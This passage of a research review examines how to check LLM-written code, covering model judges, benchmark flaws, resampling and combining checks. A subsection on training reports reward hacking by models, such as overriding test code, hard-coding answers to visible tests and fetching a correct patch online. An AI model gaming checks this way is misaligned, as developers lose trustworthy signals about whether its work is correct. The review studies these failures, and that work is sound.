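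The main objection to using a language model as a judge is that it may misread the description in the same way as the model that wrote the code. It could then approve a program that rounds 2.5 to 2 when the user wanted 3. TRAILS hides the code from the judge, which keeps the reasoning in the code from misleading it, but both models still interpret the same description and may make the same mistake.

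The benchmarks in this section probably understate the problem. Contest problems have unusually precise descriptions, and planted bugs are added to programs that were written with a correct understanding of the task. Neither tests what happens when a description has two plausible readings and the programmer picks the wrong one.

OpenAI's code reviewer and its code-writing agent, Codex, are the same underlying model, so the reviewer may repeat the writer's mistakes. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex writes by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% for comments on people's code. When the reviewer was given less computation, its ability to find known problems also fell faster on Codex's code than on people's. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is about equally effective on both so far. But if the model misreads a request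 when writing the code and again when reviewing it, it will leave no comment, and the error won't show up in these percentages.

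## Validating the checks, and selecting or training against them

Researchers measure a check's error rates on benchmarks with trusted tests or reference solutions, although users need the check for tasks that have neither. This approach is sound in principle, but the measured rates apply to a user's task only if it resembles the benchmark tasks.

### What a benchmark can show about a check

Most benchmark tasks are short and precisely described. This favours both model judges and comparisons between samples, because correct programs are less likely to disagree. The inputs are mostly numbers, strings and lists, which software can generate by the thousand, but more complicated inputs are harder to generate. Tambon and Papadakis decided against mutating inputs in TRAILS, their method of judging outputs without the code, because doing so would have required mutation rules for many data types.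 Even on contest problems that read their input as plain text, models often supplied the wrong number of values, and repairing those inputs added considerably to the cost.

A flawed benchmark can also make the worse of two checks look better. Of GPT-4's 164 HumanEval programs, 145 passed the original tests but only 125 passed HumanEval+. If we take HumanEval+ as correct, an ideal check would reject the other 39. But if we scored that check against the original tests, it would seem to raise 20 false alarms among 145 correct programs, a rate of 14%. A check that missed the same 20 wrong programs as the original tests would get a perfect score, even though it caught only 19 of the 39.

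Benchmark makers don't always notice such flaws. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which describes a benchmark where coding agents revive old software, reports 28 defects in the benchmark's checks. Of these, 24 rejected good work and two accepted bad work. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. They had run the reference solution through the checks, but this only confirms that a check agrees with the reference on the cases it covers, so it wouldn't expose a check that requires some peculiarity of the reference.

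### One reference, several accepted programs, and the truth

Liang and colleagues' August 2026 audit measured how misleading a single reference solution can be. They had two small models generate up to three tests per competition problem. An "evolved" version added six mutated inputs and kept the three tests that together caught the most faulty submissions. In both versions, one accepted program supplied the expected outputs. The score was the share of other faulty submissions that the tests caught.

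The team then froze the tests, ran the remaining accepted programs on them, and dropped every test on which any program crashed or disagreed. The table shows the apparent gain from evolving the tests, in percentage points, before and after this audit.

| Tasks and model | Gain with one reference | Gain after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Development tasks, Qwen2.5 | 10.58 | −0.02 |
| Development tasks, Qwen3.5 | 13.38 | −1.47 |
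| External tasks, Qwen2.5 | 11.58 | 2.12 |
| External tasks, Qwen3.5 | 12.57 | 2.18 |

Nearly all of the gain was an artefact of using a single reference program. Mutation often produces inputs that the task forbids, and an accepted program may return anything for them. A faulty program then counts as caught if its output differs from the reference's. Adding one more accepted program cut the apparent gains to about four points. The audit also changed which method looked best. With the same number of candidates, asking the model for more tests in separate requests beat evolving tests by 6 to 19 points.

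Agreement among several accepted programs does not guarantee that their answer is correct. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the inputs on which the programs had disagreed, without knowing what any program had returned. With the sample weighted to represent all such inputs, they jointly judged 94.41% invalid and 3.60% valid. For the 18 inputs that both considered valid, their answers agreed with the single reference in 13 cases and with another accepted program in one. The audit had therefore thrown out some good tests, and it could also have kept bad ones, since accepted programs may share a defect.

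Liang and colleagues also ran a control for a loop in which the model sees which faulty programs its earlier tests caught. Compared with separate requests, this feedback changed the score on the external tasks by −6.11 points for one model and +2.73 for the other. Feedback with the links between tests and faults shuffled changed it by −6.24 and +3.23. So almost none of the effect in either model came from the detailed results. It may have come from, for example, the longer prompt or the rough indication of progress.

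### Sampling until a program passes

A user can keep requesting programs until one passes a check. Suppose 10% of a model's programs for a task are correct, and the check accepts all of these and rejects two thirds of the wrong ones. Each new program then has a 0.1 probability of being correct and accepted, and a 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 probability of being wrong and accepted. By the acceptance formula given earlier, 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 25% of accepted programs are correct, whether they were accepted on the first attempt or the hundredth.

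The chance of ending up with a correct program does rise at first, because more attempts make it likelier that something passes. If *a* is the probability that a program is both correct and accepted, and *s* the probability that it is accepted, the chance of success with at most *N* attempts is

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Iyengar derives this formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), along with versions for several models and for checks that give scores. The table applies the formula to the example.

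| Attempts allowed | Delivers a correct program | Delivers a wrong program | Delivers nothing | At least one sample is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 19.6% | 58.8% | 21.6% | 27.1% |
| 10 | 24.8% | 74.5% | 0.6% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The last column assumes that the model writes all the permitted programs. With 100 programs, at least one is almost certainly correct, but the check can't identify which. Raising the limit from 25% to 90% would require a detection rate of 98.8%. False alarms lower the limit because they remove correct programs and leave the wrong ones. If the check also rejected a third of the correct programs, the limit would fall from 25% to 18%. Only if the check never accepted a wrong program would extra attempts be the sole effect of false alarms.

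Across many tasks, the share of accepted programs that are correct can fall as attempts increase. For example, if half the tasks are easy (90% of programs correct) and half are hard (1% correct), then with the same check, 71% of the programs accepted at the first attempt are correct. If the user keeps sampling until every task has an accepted program, the share drops to 50%, because most late acceptances come from hard tasks.

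Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real models. They checked programs with HumanEval's original tests, then used HumanEval+ to determine which were actually correct. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For some of those models, even the passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of samples could have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

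Stroebl and colleagues also scored each delivered program +1 if it was correct and subtracted a penalty if it was wrong. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models in the comparison, even if computation was free. With larger penalties, the best limit could be zero. With smaller ones, it varied widely between models, and they could not explain why. Their check was written by people and never rejected a correct program, so model-written tests could well do worse.

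Iyengar reports a seemingly opposite result for stronger models. Across 17 models, the share of wrong programs that passed HumanEval's tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both findings can hold because they use different denominators. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, then 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only 5% of its passing programs are wrong.

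Iyengar's result is more troubling for anyone validating a check, because the same tests detected 98.5% of one model's mistakes and 69% of another's. A detection rate measured on last year's model may therefore be much too high for this year's model, whose remaining mistakes are subtler.

When a check gives a score, the user can choose the threshold for accepting code. *ROC-n-reroll* proves that accuracy under resampling depends only on the check's ROC curve, which plots its detection rate against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. The best threshold also depends on how many attempts the user can make. In Iyengar's data from SWE-bench Verified, a language model scored a coding agent's patches. With one attempt per issue, delivering only patches that scored at least 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the threshold blocked some correct patches and there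 was no other patch to deliver. That measure counts an undelivered patch as a failure, so a user who is worried about wrong patches might still prefer the threshold.

Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, chooses the models, the number of samples and the strictness of the check. On new tasks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. However, someone must first supply similar tasks with correct verdicts.

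Selection can also fail because the check and the programs reflect the same misunderstanding of the task. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added one misleading sentence to each task description and left the hidden tests unchanged. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote 64 programs for each HumanEval+ task, along with tests to choose among them. The share of tasks on which it chose a correct program fell from 85.8% to 72.0%. The share on which it chose a wrong program even though a correct one was available rose from 4.7% to 12.0%.

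In one case, a smaller change in behaviour caused the failure. The added sentence implied that the lists were sorted, and the chosen program assumed that every number after the first even one was also even. None of the model's tests mixed odd and even numbers in a way that would have exposed this. The experiment treats the hidden tests as the user's real intention, which is fair when the user has made a mistake in the request, although a program that relies on a stated condition is arguably correct for the description it was given.

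### Using a check as a reward

Developers also use checks to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several programs for a task, each program receives a reward, and training makes programs with higher rewards more likely. The reward can be 1 for passing a set of tests and 0 for failing, or a score from a model judge. One common method, GRPO, takes each program's reward, subtracts the average reward of all the programs written for that task, and divides the result by the standard deviation of their rewards.

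Suppose a group contains one correct program, one wrong program that passes the tests and two that fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so after the adjustment the first two get +1 and the others get −1. Training then reinforces the wrong program that passed as strongly as the correct one. With the check from the resampling example, three quarters of the rewarded programs would be wrong.

Training against a check, unlike resampling, changes the model. If some kind of wrong program reliably passes, the model will write it more often, and the check will catch a smaller share of wrong programs as training continues. Researchers call it reward hacking when the model exploits a weakness in the check instead of solving the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) classes reward hacking as a special case of wrong acceptance and gives the example of an agent that retrieves the correct patch from the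 internet. Wrong rejections also harm training, because they penalise correct behaviour.

Models that learn to game tests in one environment can also do it on other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment where they could get the reward by overriding the code that tests their answers, then measured how often they gamed the tests on HumanEval. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 3% before any training to 38% afterwards. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after a first stage of training on examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, the models hard-coded the answers to the visible tests instead of overriding the test code. A program for task 58 could do this by returning [2, 3] whenever its inputs were the two lists in the example.

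Someone who trains without trusted answers may not notice reward hacking. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026), accuracy on the training reward climbed steeply on two sets of reasoning problems, while accuracy on held-out problems, which requires an oracle to measure, stagnated or fluctuated. *ATGen* (2025) presents a higher reward curve as evidence that its test writer trains code models better than an older test writer. But the reward only measures how often the programs passed each writer's tests, so easier tests would also raise it.

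Changing the form of the reward has given mixed results. With an all-or-nothing reward, the model learns nothing from a task on which every program fails. Rewarding the share of tests passed avoids that, but *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable improvement, because the extra signal didn't consistently push the model towards programs that pass every test. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tried a reward from static checks, which inspect the code without running it. Used alone, this reward improved three of four models. That is surprising, because static checks don't test a program's output, and it suggests that these models' weaknesses included writing well-formed code.

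### Training a model to write better tests

Another approach is to train the model that writes the tests. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write both programs and tests. In the first stage, a test earns a reward if the reference solution passes it and it isn't a copy of an example. This alone would encourage trivial tests. In the second stage, the model is given a wrong program, and its test earns a reward only if the reference passes and the wrong program fails. Starting with the second stage didn't work, because the model almost never earned the reward.

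The table shows the results on LiveCodeBench for a model with seven billion parameters. The model wrote one test for each of 32 programs, and the program that passed the most of these tests was selected.

| How the program was chosen | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A single program | 28.56% | 37.03% |
| Best of 32 by the model's own tests | 43.01% | 48.79% |
| The same, after filtering with public tests | 46.15% | 54.75% |

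Before training, the public tests alone gave 45.99%, so the model's own tests added almost nothing. They were more useful after training. The finished model needs no reference solution, but training it required one for every task. From 25,433 problems, Xu and colleagues kept 6,318 that had at least 50 tests and a solution that passed them all. During training, they scored programs with the dataset's tests, never with the model's own. The experiment therefore supports training a test writer on tasks that have an oracle and using it on tasks that don't, but it isn't evidence for training programs against generated tests.

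A single reference solution also decided which tests earned a reward, so the inflation Liang and colleagues measured could occur here. The model had to predict the reference's output, which should make it harder to earn a reward with forbidden inputs, but the reward doesn't exclude them.

Xu and colleagues also calculated how many tests such a selection needs. Let α be the probability that a test's expected output is wrong, and δ the lowest probability, over the wrong programs, that a valid test exposes one. If the tests are independent, δ is larger than α, and at least one of *N* programs is correct, then *K* tests lead to a wrong choice with probability at most

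(N − 1) exp(−K(δ − α)²/2)

The difference δ − α appears because, in the worst case, every test with a wrong answer favours a wrong program. With 32 programs and δ = 0.4, a 95% guarantee takes 143 tests if α = 0.1 and 1,286 if α = 0.3. If a misreading makes α larger than δ, the guarantee no longer holds, and more tests may only make the wrong choice more likely.

### Combining checks

Each check misses different faults, so a user may want several. For each check, the table lists an error from the earlier sections that it can miss and something that could expose that error.

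| Check | An error it can miss | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples | Every program rounds 2.5 to 2, but the user wants 3 | Asking the user |
| Tests written by the model | The program is wrong only for passengers aged exactly 60 | A solver that compares it with another program |
| The property "the output is sorted" | The program always returns an empty list | One test with a non-empty answer |
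| Proof against a postcondition | The postcondition itself accepts incomplete lists | Known outputs for a few inputs |
| TRAILS | The program crashes whenever *x* is larger than *y* | Counting a crash on a valid input as a failure |

How much a second check adds depends on whether it misses the same wrong programs as the first. In the resampling example, one check that detects two thirds of wrong programs limits success to 25%. If the user adds a second check with the same detection rate and independent errors, and accepts only programs that pass both, the limit rises to 50%. A third such check raises it to 75%. If all three miss the same wrong programs, the limit stays at 25%. False alarms also accumulate. Three independent checks that each reject 20% of correct programs would together reject 49% of them.

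In *Enhancing Large Language Models in Coding Through Multi-Perspective Self-Consistency*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 200 programs, 50 specifications in Python and 100 test cases for each task. Their method links items that agree, such as a program and a test it passes, or a specification and a test it allows. It gives every item a score, keeping the scores of linked items close, and returns the program with the highest score. The method extends CodeT, which uses only programs and tests.

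On HumanEval, a single program was correct 68.38% of the time. Tests alone raised this by 13.94 percentage points, and specifications alone by 9.92. Together they added 15.00 points, compared with the almost 24 they would have added if they had helped on different tasks. Adding specifications to the tests gained just 0.02 points on HumanEval+ but about three on MBPP. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method's value in real projects "remains largely unexplored".

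Tambon and Papadakis also counted how often three checks agreed. The table breaks down the contest programs from the previous section that Qwen3-Coder judged correctly in all three runs.

| Checks that were right every time | Wrong programs | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the plain step-by-step judge | 27 | 1 |
| Only HoarePrompt | 5 | 12 |
| Only TRAILS | 14 | 48 |
| Plain judge and HoarePrompt | 44 | 14 |
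| Plain judge and TRAILS | 11 | 3 |
| HoarePrompt and TRAILS | 1 | 15 |
| All three | 33 | 15 |

HoarePrompt consistently rejected more wrong programs than TRAILS did. But added to the plain judge, HoarePrompt would catch only six more wrong programs, compared with 15 for TRAILS, probably because HoarePrompt reads the code, as the plain judge does. The drawback of TRAILS is that it consistently accepted only 18 of the 33 correct programs that the plain judge consistently accepted.

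Votes among judges show the same effect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *k* is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors, the answer is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine language models with φ = 0.391, this gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with almost none if their errors were independent. The models were judging how two sentences relate, so the figure for code may differ.

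Voting can even make results worse. Iyengar shows that voting lowers the limit on resampling whenever it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This happened on 61% of a set of mathematics problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. But on a set of science questions, using nine judge calls instead of one raised success by up to 4.8 points.

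During training, having verifiers vote may not address correlated errors at all. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that when a verifier misjudges one answer to a question, it is more likely to misjudge the others, though differences in difficulty may explain part of this. The paper argues that adding verifiers to a vote does not remove that correlation.

He, Wang and colleagues compared two ways to improve program selection: adding more of the same evidence and adding a different kind. With the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and task descriptions that contained a misleading sentence, the original selection was correct on 77.03% of tasks. More tests from the same test writer added 0.97 percentage points, and more programs slightly lowered the result. A separate auditor, which assessed how robust each program was without relying on the misleading sentence, added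 4.73 points. The researchers knew that the sentence was false when they designed the auditor, but a user who had written it by mistake would have no reason to tell a check to ignore it.
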